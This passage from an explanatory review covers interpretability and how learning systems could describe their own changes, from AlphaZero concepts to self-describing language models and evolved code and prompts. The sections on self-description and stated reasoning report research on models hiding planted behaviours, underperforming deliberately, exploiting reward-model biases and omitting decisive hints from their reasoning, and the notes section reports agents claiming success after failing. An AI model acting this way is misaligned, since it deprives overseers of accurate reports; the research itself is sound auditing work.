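The results so far concern a finished network, but Nanda and colleagues also followed the trigonometric mechanism through training, which comes closer to describing an update. They measured how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and how well it would do without them. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism grew while the score on unseen pairs stayed low. Between then and pass 14,000, a penalty on large weights removed most of what the network had memorised, and the score on unseen pairs suddenly rose.

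The measurements show that the network was learning something useful during thousands of passes when the test score gave no sign of it. Researchers can calculate them only after training, because the calculation requires the five frequencies from the finished network. The measurements also summarise thousands of updates without showing what any single update did. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls it an open problem to explain how training unfolds as well as researchers can explain the resulting algorithms.

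### Attribution graphs for language models

A large language model has far too many units for anyone to examine one by one, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces its output for one particular prompt. The method has these steps:

1. Researchers train a second set of components to imitate the calculations inside the model. It has many more parts than the layers it imitates, but only a few are active at a time. These parts are called features.
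2. They label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most.
3. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.
4. They discard the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph.
5. They strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a graph might connect a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and the Texas feature to the word "Austin". If suppressing the Texas feature and activating one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", this would be good evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

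The graph is still partly a surrogate, because its features belong to components that imitate the model. The method adds unlabelled error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and a path traced back to one of these terms explains nothing before it. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both how often the imitation alone would choose the same next word as the model and how much of the influence on that word runs through labelled features, because a high value for one does not guarantee a high value for the other.

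By design, the original method also takes the model's attention as given, meaning which earlier words supply information to which later ones. A graph can therefore show what the model did with the word "Dallas" without explaining why the model attended to that word. And because each graph covers one prompt, a collection of them does not amount to a general rule. A tree from TREPAN gives an answer for every case, but a reader of attribution graphs has to guess whether the same path would appear if the question were reworded.

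### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Surrogates and mechanisms both have to be expressed in words or formulas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, learned chess by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that researchers could predict many familiar chess concepts from the activity of the network's units. That method requires a list of known concepts, whereas Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not yet have.

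They represented a concept as a direction in one layer of the network, which is a list of weights, one for each unit. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let z⁺ be the activity of the layer at some step of the preferred line, z⁻ its activity at the same step of an inferior one, and v the direction. The method looks for the v with the smallest total size such that

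v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the products. Suppose that a layer has three units, with activity (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) in the preferred line and (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) in the inferior one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 0.9 and 0.1, so it separates the two lines using only one unit. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

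Most directions the method finds are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. They trained this version on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

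The second filter, for novelty, kept a direction only if activity patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than those from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the directions left by the first filter. About 175 of 10,000 candidates would survive both filters. Because the novelty test compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, it cannot establish that no grandmaster has ever had the idea.

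The student network learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on those examples also improved its performance on random positions more. The examples may therefore have been better training material in general, as well as teaching the specific concept.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The study tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept, or learned which puzzles belonged together.

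A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

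In one puzzle illustrating the concept, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, and White stood better. With the pawn still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. In a second puzzle for this concept, the key was a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

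Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but that description would fit a great many chess games. Their graph links the new concepts to named ones, such as control of space and the recapture of pieces, but it shows only which concepts tend to occur together.

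The evidence that the grandmasters learned is suggestive but weak. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if the 13 concepts are treated as separate observations, the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.31, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors, not seven. A test based only on whether each concept's results went up or down gives a p-value of 0.11.

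The study also had no comparison group. The puzzles after the lesson may have been easier by chance, although the researchers had allocated them at random. Schut and colleagues also say that the lesson may have led the players to look for odd, unnatural moves in general. They consider this less likely with players who routinely search for such moves, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

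### Learning from a system that supplies no symbols

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they learned them from a network that did not express them in symbols. Michie's highest criterion, the ultra-strong one, includes the strong criterion, so a system that cannot express its knowledge in symbols should not be able to meet it. The comprehensibility test of Muggleton and colleagues requires a program for people to read. People may be able to acquire AlphaZero's concepts even though no such program exists for them.

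Chess coaches have long taught with sets of puzzles on a common theme, and specialists in many fields teach apprentices skills that they cannot put into rules. Examples can also fail, as they did with the chess experts whom Michie and Hayes-Michie consulted, who had one long game and no indication of which moves belonged to the same idea. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study had several positions for each concept, which a program had selected using the network's internal activity. That selection may have given them some of the guidance that a rule would otherwise provide.

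The study cannot show that AlphaZero meets the ultra-strong criterion, because that criterion requires people to do better than others who study the same data alone, and the study's lessons consisted only of data. A suitable trial would give one group puzzles selected by concept, a second group equally difficult puzzles chosen at random from AlphaZero's games, and a third group the selected puzzles with a written rule. If the first group did better than the second, teaching would not require symbols, and the ability to teach would have to be treated separately from symbolic form. If only the third group did better, Michie's ordering of the criteria would stand.

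## Can a language model say what its training changed?

The networks that play chess or add numbers cannot describe themselves, so researchers have to work out their rules. A language model can at least answer questions about itself. If it could correctly state what a round of training had changed, it would come close to meeting Michie's strong criterion for each update as well as for the finished model.

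Ordinary sentences can count as symbolic form if they are specific enough to check. "I recommend the riskier of two investments" is specific enough, but "I have become more helpful" hardly is, because it is unclear which answers would contradict it.

A language model's statement of what it has learned must also be true of the model, a condition Michie could take for granted. When ID3 prints a decision tree, the tree is the model, so the printout cannot misdescribe it. A language model's account of itself is more text generated from its weights, and it may be fluent but false. Checking such an account is harder than checking the explanations of ILP programs that language models wrote for people, because researchers could compare those explanations with the printed program.

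### Asking for a rule that the training never stated

Experiments on this question rely on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The usual design has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a rule or habit and write examples that follow it without stating it.
2. They fine-tune a model on the examples.
3. In a new conversation that contains none of the examples, they ask the model to describe what it learned.
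4. They compare the answer with the hidden rule, and with the answers they would get if the model had learned nothing.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about where five cities, identified only by number, lay in relation to known cities. One statement put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. Every point on a circle around Sydney fits that distance, so the model had to combine several statements to identify the city as Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not easily guess the answer from a nearby city. When asked which cities the numbers stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average.

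The models probably inferred this during training. When the researchers included up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so the fine-tuned models probably weren't recalling examples and combining them when they answered.

In another task, models trained on inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions. They could write down most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with some that combined multiplication and addition. In a third task, models had to learn from single coin tosses whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Their answers were not very accurate. Yet in 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on by looking at the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. So training had left more information in the weights than the models' answers conveyed.

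In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues studied whether models can describe their acquired habits, and not only facts about the training data such as a city or a function. They called this ability behavioural self-awareness. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Introspection Adapters*: fine-tuned models can sometimes describe such behaviour, but unreliably.

The 2026 paper *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* studied models that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. The models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings moved back after further training corrected their behavior. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code. A developer can use such a rating to notice that something has gone wrong, but the rating does not contain a rule. In *Minimal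 and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) induced self-awareness with a very small update, but found that it worked separately for each task. A model that can describe one habit may therefore be unable to describe another.

Some successes also have a simple explanation. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained a model to begin its answers with arbitrary words and found that it could then predict its own first word without being trained to do so. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate each prompt with a word and gave the same word when asked about the prompt.

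### Training a model to describe its own changes

If untrained self-description is unreliable, one can train for it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, did so with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model and remove again. They made thousands of copies of one model and fine-tuned each on a different topic. They then trained a single adapter so that every copy, with the adapter attached, would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. If Mᵢ is a copy, A the adapter, q the question and yᵢ the right answer, training looks for the A that minimises

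(1/n) Σ −log p(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A attached).

This sum is small when every copy gives a high probability to its own correct answer. The copies' other weights stay fixed, so the adapter has to learn a general way to get descriptions from the copies.

Each copy mentioned its topic only when a message began with a secret code. One copy, for example, brought up basketball if the user's code started with 432. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 by how closely they matched the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

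The adapter could find the topic without the code, but a second adapter, trained to name the code, got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested. The copy had learned "if the code begins with 432, mention basketball", and the method recovered only "mention basketball". Michie's chess rule would be of little use in that form, because a reader would learn from it that some positions are illegal but not which ones.

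The adapters also generalized poorly. An adapter that Goel and colleagues trained to recover news headlines scored 4.22 on that task, but the topic adapter scored 1.25, close to the minimum.

Shenoy and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of behaviours, including harmful advice and deliberate underperformance. They also added a stage of training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to reveal them. An automated investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool.

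Another test model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Across 100 questions, the model's answers described 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. None of the answers stated what the habits had in common, which was that the model was trying to get high scores from the reward model, so a reader would still have to infer this from the 16 habits.

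The adapter also reported behaviours that the models did not have. It reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of its answers about two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8 per cent of its answers about models with other faults. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately and these rates held in general, 1,000 answers would include 33 true reports from the 100 answers about such models and about 142 false reports from the other 900, so fewer than one report in five would be true. An auditor could still use the reports to decide which models to examine first.

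### Unplanned changes and single updates

In these tests the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew what a correct description would contain. But ordinary fine-tuning can have unplanned side effects. For example, training a model on customer-service conversations may also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models published by others. They measured how each had changed on 1,523 harmful requests, then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud or privacy. Their best adapter processes the original model's activity separately from the change due to fine-tuning. The table shows how often each method was right about models it had not trained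 on.

| Original model and type of category | Asking the model directly | Always giving the commonest answer | Separate classifier | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | 12.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, new categories | 22.3% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | 29.4% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Gemma3-12B, new categories | 31.8% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 51.9% |

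Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. With one, they beat always giving the most common answer by at most about eight points. A separate classifier, which reads the model's internal activity and outputs only a label, beat the adapter in three of the four rows on a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results alone do not show a clear practical advantage for the adapter, though unlike the classifier, it can also write a description.

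In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a copy of a model to describe weight changes that they temporarily added to its own weights. The questions gave no hint of the content, unlike Goel and colleagues' question, which revealed that the answer was a topic. In a quarter of the training cases, the researchers added either no change or a random one, and the correct response was that there was nothing to report.

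On new updates, the reader produced at least one correct description in 100 attempts for 16 per cent of behaviours and 2 per cent of facts. These figures overstate its usefulness, because a user who received 100 different descriptions would not know which one to believe. The reader does extract some information, however, since it gave the true description a higher probability when it carried the matching update than when it carried another of the same type. The difference in the natural logarithm of the probability was 0.1255 per token, the unit of text that a language model processes. This makes each token about 13 per cent more likely, and a correct description of twenty tokens about twelve times as likely.

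Chen and colleagues also used the reader in reverse, to calculate from a description which weights to change. Using a description of a model that maintains safety, they removed 0.5 per cent of the rows of weights in the original model, and its refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9 to 64.1 per cent. When they used a description of a model that refuses less, refusals fell to 55.4 per cent. This is a small step towards the two-level software Muggleton and Michie wanted, in which editing the readable level changes what the program does.

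### When behaviour and description come apart

A model can also learn to follow a rule while becoming worse at stating it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes, either by having it imitate recipes without them or by rewarding it for leaving them out. With either method, the share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4 per cent to about 90 per cent. But when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would avoid and a traditional chef would use, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five after imitation and 0.07 after rewards, down from 0.48 before training. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training data did not help.

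The likely reason is that the model had learned to avoid the words, since it also stopped mentioning the ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. That would make the rule hard to report, because the report would have to name an ingredient such as garlic. The result may therefore not apply to other kinds of rule, and it comes from a small study of one model.

Agarwal told the untrained model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. It named at least one of the five in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no such training. A model can therefore give a partly correct description of its training by guessing what people usually ban.

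*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found the same weakness in models' predictions of their own conduct, such as whether they would give in to pressure or misuse a tool. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed the models the exact test items. But answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28, so the models' predictions about themselves seem to have described a typical AI system.

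### Does the account have to come from the model itself?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds, since you can tell that you are hungry without observing your behaviour. Researchers test for something similar in language models by training two models to predict the first one's behaviour from the same records of it. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it may be using information that the second model lacks.

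Results conflict on whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model did, but in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other. Models can also appear to have special access to their own states when they do not. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model usually reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was, and another model that read the sentence could judge the temperature equally well.

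Michie required a readable and correct account of what the system had learned, so his criterion does not depend on how this dispute ends. A separate program that translates weight changes into accurate sentences would be as useful to a reader as a model that describes itself. It matters more whether the account stays correct. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may store a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences, so that an accurate report only retrieves the stored fact. Such a report could become out of date if later training changed the preferences but not the stored fact.

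### Stated reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what produced the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by putting a hint to the answer in the prompt and checking whether a model that used the hint mentioned it in its reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models acknowledged the hints they used in only a minority of cases. In the other cases, the reasoning gave an argument for the answer but left out the hint that decided it.

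The problem may grow with newer models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview found this model substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning. Even faithful reasoning would explain only one answer at a time, as an attribution graph does, so someone would still have to infer from many answers what training had changed.

### How much of the processing can reach words

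Some parts of a model's processing may be impossible for it to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity in that layer at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. E is an average over positions and a thousand prompts, so a connection that matters in only one context has little effect on J_ℓ. Multiplying a layer's current activity by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce, now or later.

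When Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted. The list of concepts active inside the model also included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers found that only a few such concepts are strongly active at a time. When they suppressed this activity, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. They conclude that a model can report only a small part of its processing. If an update affects only the rest, the model may be unable to describe the change, however skilfully someone asks.

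The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also lists words without connecting them. In a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, the list included "reward" and "bias". These words point towards the common cause that was missing from the output of Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, but a researcher still has to work out what the words mean together.

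Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new concepts from its internal activity largely reversed the improvement. This is evidence that what a model is ready to say influences how it acts. It also complicates teaching a model to describe its behaviour, because the training may change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar observed such a change when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own conduct.

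### What a successful test would require

To test whether the model's statement is accurate, researchers could give it to people who have not seen the training data and ask them to predict the model's answers to new cases. A second group would receive a statement about a different update. If both groups predicted equally well, the first statement would contain nothing specific to the change it was supposed to describe. Researchers could also question a model that had not been updated, which should report no change.

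The researchers should score these predictions against what the model does, without asking it whether the description is right. If the statement is that the model mentions basketball when a code begins with 432, they can send it codes beginning with 431, 432 and 433 and count the mentions. They can then remove the update and check that the mentions stop. A statement that left out the code would fail the first check, because the model would not mention basketball in ordinary conversation.

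Completeness is the hardest requirement to test. When researchers plant the changes themselves, they can count how many the model reports, including the conditions under which they apply. Nobody has a list of the changes made by an ordinary fine-tune. Yoshida and colleagues had to make one by measuring 13 categories of safety, so they could not have detected whether a model had also become worse at arithmetic.

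## Can a system learn by rewriting text or code?

Some newer systems learn by editing a program, a prompt (the written instructions a model receives) or a file of notes, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. This avoids the problem of inaccurate self-descriptions, because anyone can compare the versions before and after an edit.

Most of these systems repeat a simple loop in which a language model proposes an edit and the system tests it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the version that Google DeepMind built to improve algorithms:

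1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns a score.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of lines to find and lines to put in their place.
4. The system makes the edit, and the evaluator scores the result.
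5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

The database also keeps a variety of programs besides the best one, because a search that edits only the best program can get stuck.

FunSearch, a 2023 forerunner from the same laboratory, evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of outputs from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of outputs. Both depend on an automatic score, so they cannot work on problems that need manual experiments. Choosing the score can also be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

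### A formula for assigning jobs

One of AlphaEvolve's programs assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle, so those processors are stranded. Let *c* be the processor capacity that a job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* the same ratio for memory. The program, which is seven lines long, gives each machine with enough room the score

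−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ.

Suppose that an earlier version had only the first two terms. The edit would then be:

```
- return -(c + m)
+ return -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Take a job that needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory, and two machines with room for it:

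| Machine | Free capacity | c | m | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.625 | −4.875 |
| B | 10 processors, 20 GB | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The old version chooses A and the new one chooses B. Two such jobs on A would use all its processors and leave 48 GB of memory unusable. On B they would leave 2 processors and 4 GB free, in the same proportion as before.

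A reader can see from this edit that the new terms penalise uneven use, and can work out which jobs will move. An engineer can also see that the formula divides by zero if a job needs no memory. If the new terms cause trouble, she can delete them.

The edit includes no explanation of why the first two terms help. They favour emptier machines, whereas a common packing rule, best fit, chooses the fullest machine that still has room. Which is better depends on the jobs, and the formula contains no information about them. The original code also misleadingly calls *c* and *m* "residuals", though they are the shares the job would use, not what would be left over.

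Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then introduced it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The developers chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network for the task, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict. The comparison is their own, but readability apparently did not reduce performance in this case.

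### What longer runs produce

Other evolved programs are much harder to follow. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers. This took 15 successive edits, which changed the starting values, the measure of error and the optimisation method, among other things. Many of the new lines have comments, but not always reliable ones. One comment describes using a smaller starting scale and the next describes increasing it slightly, but the code below them multiplies the scale by 0.2. The second comment may refer to an earlier version.

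Mathematicians can trust this search program's result without understanding the program, because they can check the 48 multiplications by algebra. No such proof shows that a scheduling rule will suit next year's jobs, so being able to read the rule is more useful.

Other groups soon built open-source systems of the same type, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another such system matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Edits to the algorithm's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

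The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. In these cases, the later rounds had achieved little that ordinary tuning could not. Weight training also adjusts numbers to raise a score, although here the numbers are few and have names.

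Reading every edit would waste a lot of time, since about 30 per cent of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. But the winning programs had short ancestries, with a median of six generations in mathematics and four in programming, out of 100 rounds. A reader who wants to know how the final program came about can skip the edits outside that ancestry.

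Readable programs can also fail Michie's weak criterion by doing no better on new data. On the programming tasks, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems tested, meaning that their scores improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's private rating fell by 1,610 points although its public score had improved. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

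### Rewriting a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to prompts. The system runs a language model on a few examples and records its reasoning, tool use and any evaluator feedback, such as an error message. A language model reads this record and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same examples, the system adds it to a pool and tests it on more examples. The system chooses the next prompt to edit from those that do best on at least one example, leaving out any prompt if another does at least as well on every example.

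One of the prompts was for a program that answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt was only a request for a second query, based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. The evolved prompt includes the advice to "avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" and an example in which the question concerns the population of a whole region but the summary covers only one parish, so the second query should name the region. A reader can guess that earlier queries had repeated the question, and can judge whether the advice will suit other subjects.

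Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights to make successful answers more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small model. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Trials used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two searches) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
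| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 trials on every task. GEPA gained more on average with about a sixth as many, and most of its trials only compared candidate prompts. Part of its advantage may come from the original prompts, which were very simple. A careful person might have written better ones.

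GEPA's largest gains were on tasks where the model needed to know what procedure to follow. GRPO beat GEPA on AIME by six percentage points, or about two problems in 30. Advice that makes a model better at competition mathematics is probably harder to write than instructions on what to search for.

Engineers can also reuse a prompt on a different model. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, another company's model, from 53.03 to 62.03, compared with 65.22 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Weight changes cannot simply be copied between two such different models.

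The researchers then reversed the score to search for a prompt that would make the model perform worse. The resulting prompt kept the instructions to give the same answer in the same format, but added that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME fell from 76 to 10 per cent because the model ended most of its answers with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Every sentence in the prompt is easy to understand, but a reader would be unlikely to predict this effect.

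### Notes and skills

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. Many agents now keep written lessons from their work. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), each skill is a text file of instructions with helper scripts. The agent revises the file after seeing how a task turned out, and restructures or replaces the skill if its success rate falls too low.

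Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested rules of the form "when this happens, do that" on 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. The agent attempted each task four times. When told only whether it had succeeded, an agent based on Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as without memory and solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. Notes written by one model also helped another.

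These results are weaker than they look. The agent faced the same 97 tasks again, so it could succeed by remembering the answers it had received. Even with that help, it failed every attempt at 62 of the 84 difficult tasks. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

A written skill may depend on assumptions it doesn't state. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails to pick up a coffee pot until the agent changes the gripper's angle. The repaired program passes further tests and seems worth keeping, but a different handle, camera or robot may need another approach.

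Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, measured what happens when such an assumption stops being true. In one test, an agent adds people to a calendar event through a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests" without announcing the change. The service still accepts the old name but ignores it, so the agent creates an event with no participants and reports success.

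In tests where the documentation did not explain what certain values meant, agents without experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, and agents with outdated experience succeeded 23 per cent of the time. If a share *q* of the tools has changed, the average success rate with experience is

100(1 − q) + 23q.

This equals 63 when *q* is about 0.48. At these rates, experience helps on average until nearly half of the tools have changed. But the average does not show how dangerous the failures are, because the agents reported success in 92 per cent of them.

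The same problem arose with conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and skills. Unlike a weight, an outdated note is easy to correct once someone knows it is wrong. But telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them check the result of their action helped, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

Agents must also decide which skills to keep. A common method scores a reusable part by multiplying its size by how often it occurs in past solutions, so a part with five operations that occurs three times scores 15. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 people built patterns from simple shapes and saved any parts they wanted to reuse. Their choices took account of the patterns likely to come next, and neither the common method nor a language model reproduced this behavior. A library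 built only to shorten past solutions may therefore contain different concepts from those a person would choose.

### Programs that reproduce mistakes

The loop can also produce a description of how someone else reasons. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applied it to wrong answers in ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

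Their method starts with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model is given this program and one wrong answer, and suggests changes to at most two, four or eight lines, with five attempts at each limit. The researchers run all 15 results and keep those that reproduce the wrong answer, allowing up to two incorrect cells in larger grids. In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that replaces "least common" with "rightmost". This simpler rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so a teacher could see what the person may have overlooked.

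After the researchers removed apparent slips and copied grids, the programs reproduced 49.1 per cent of 7,402 wrong answers from people. For language models, the figure ranged from 51.5 to 62.8 per cent. The programs for human errors differed from the correct programs by an average of 2.84 edited lines. They were 19.1 per cent shorter than correct programs written by hand, while programs the same method produced for correct answers were only 5.2 per cent shorter. This suggests that people often settled for simpler rules. But the method can replace lines and not add them, so it may miss rules more complicated than the correct one.

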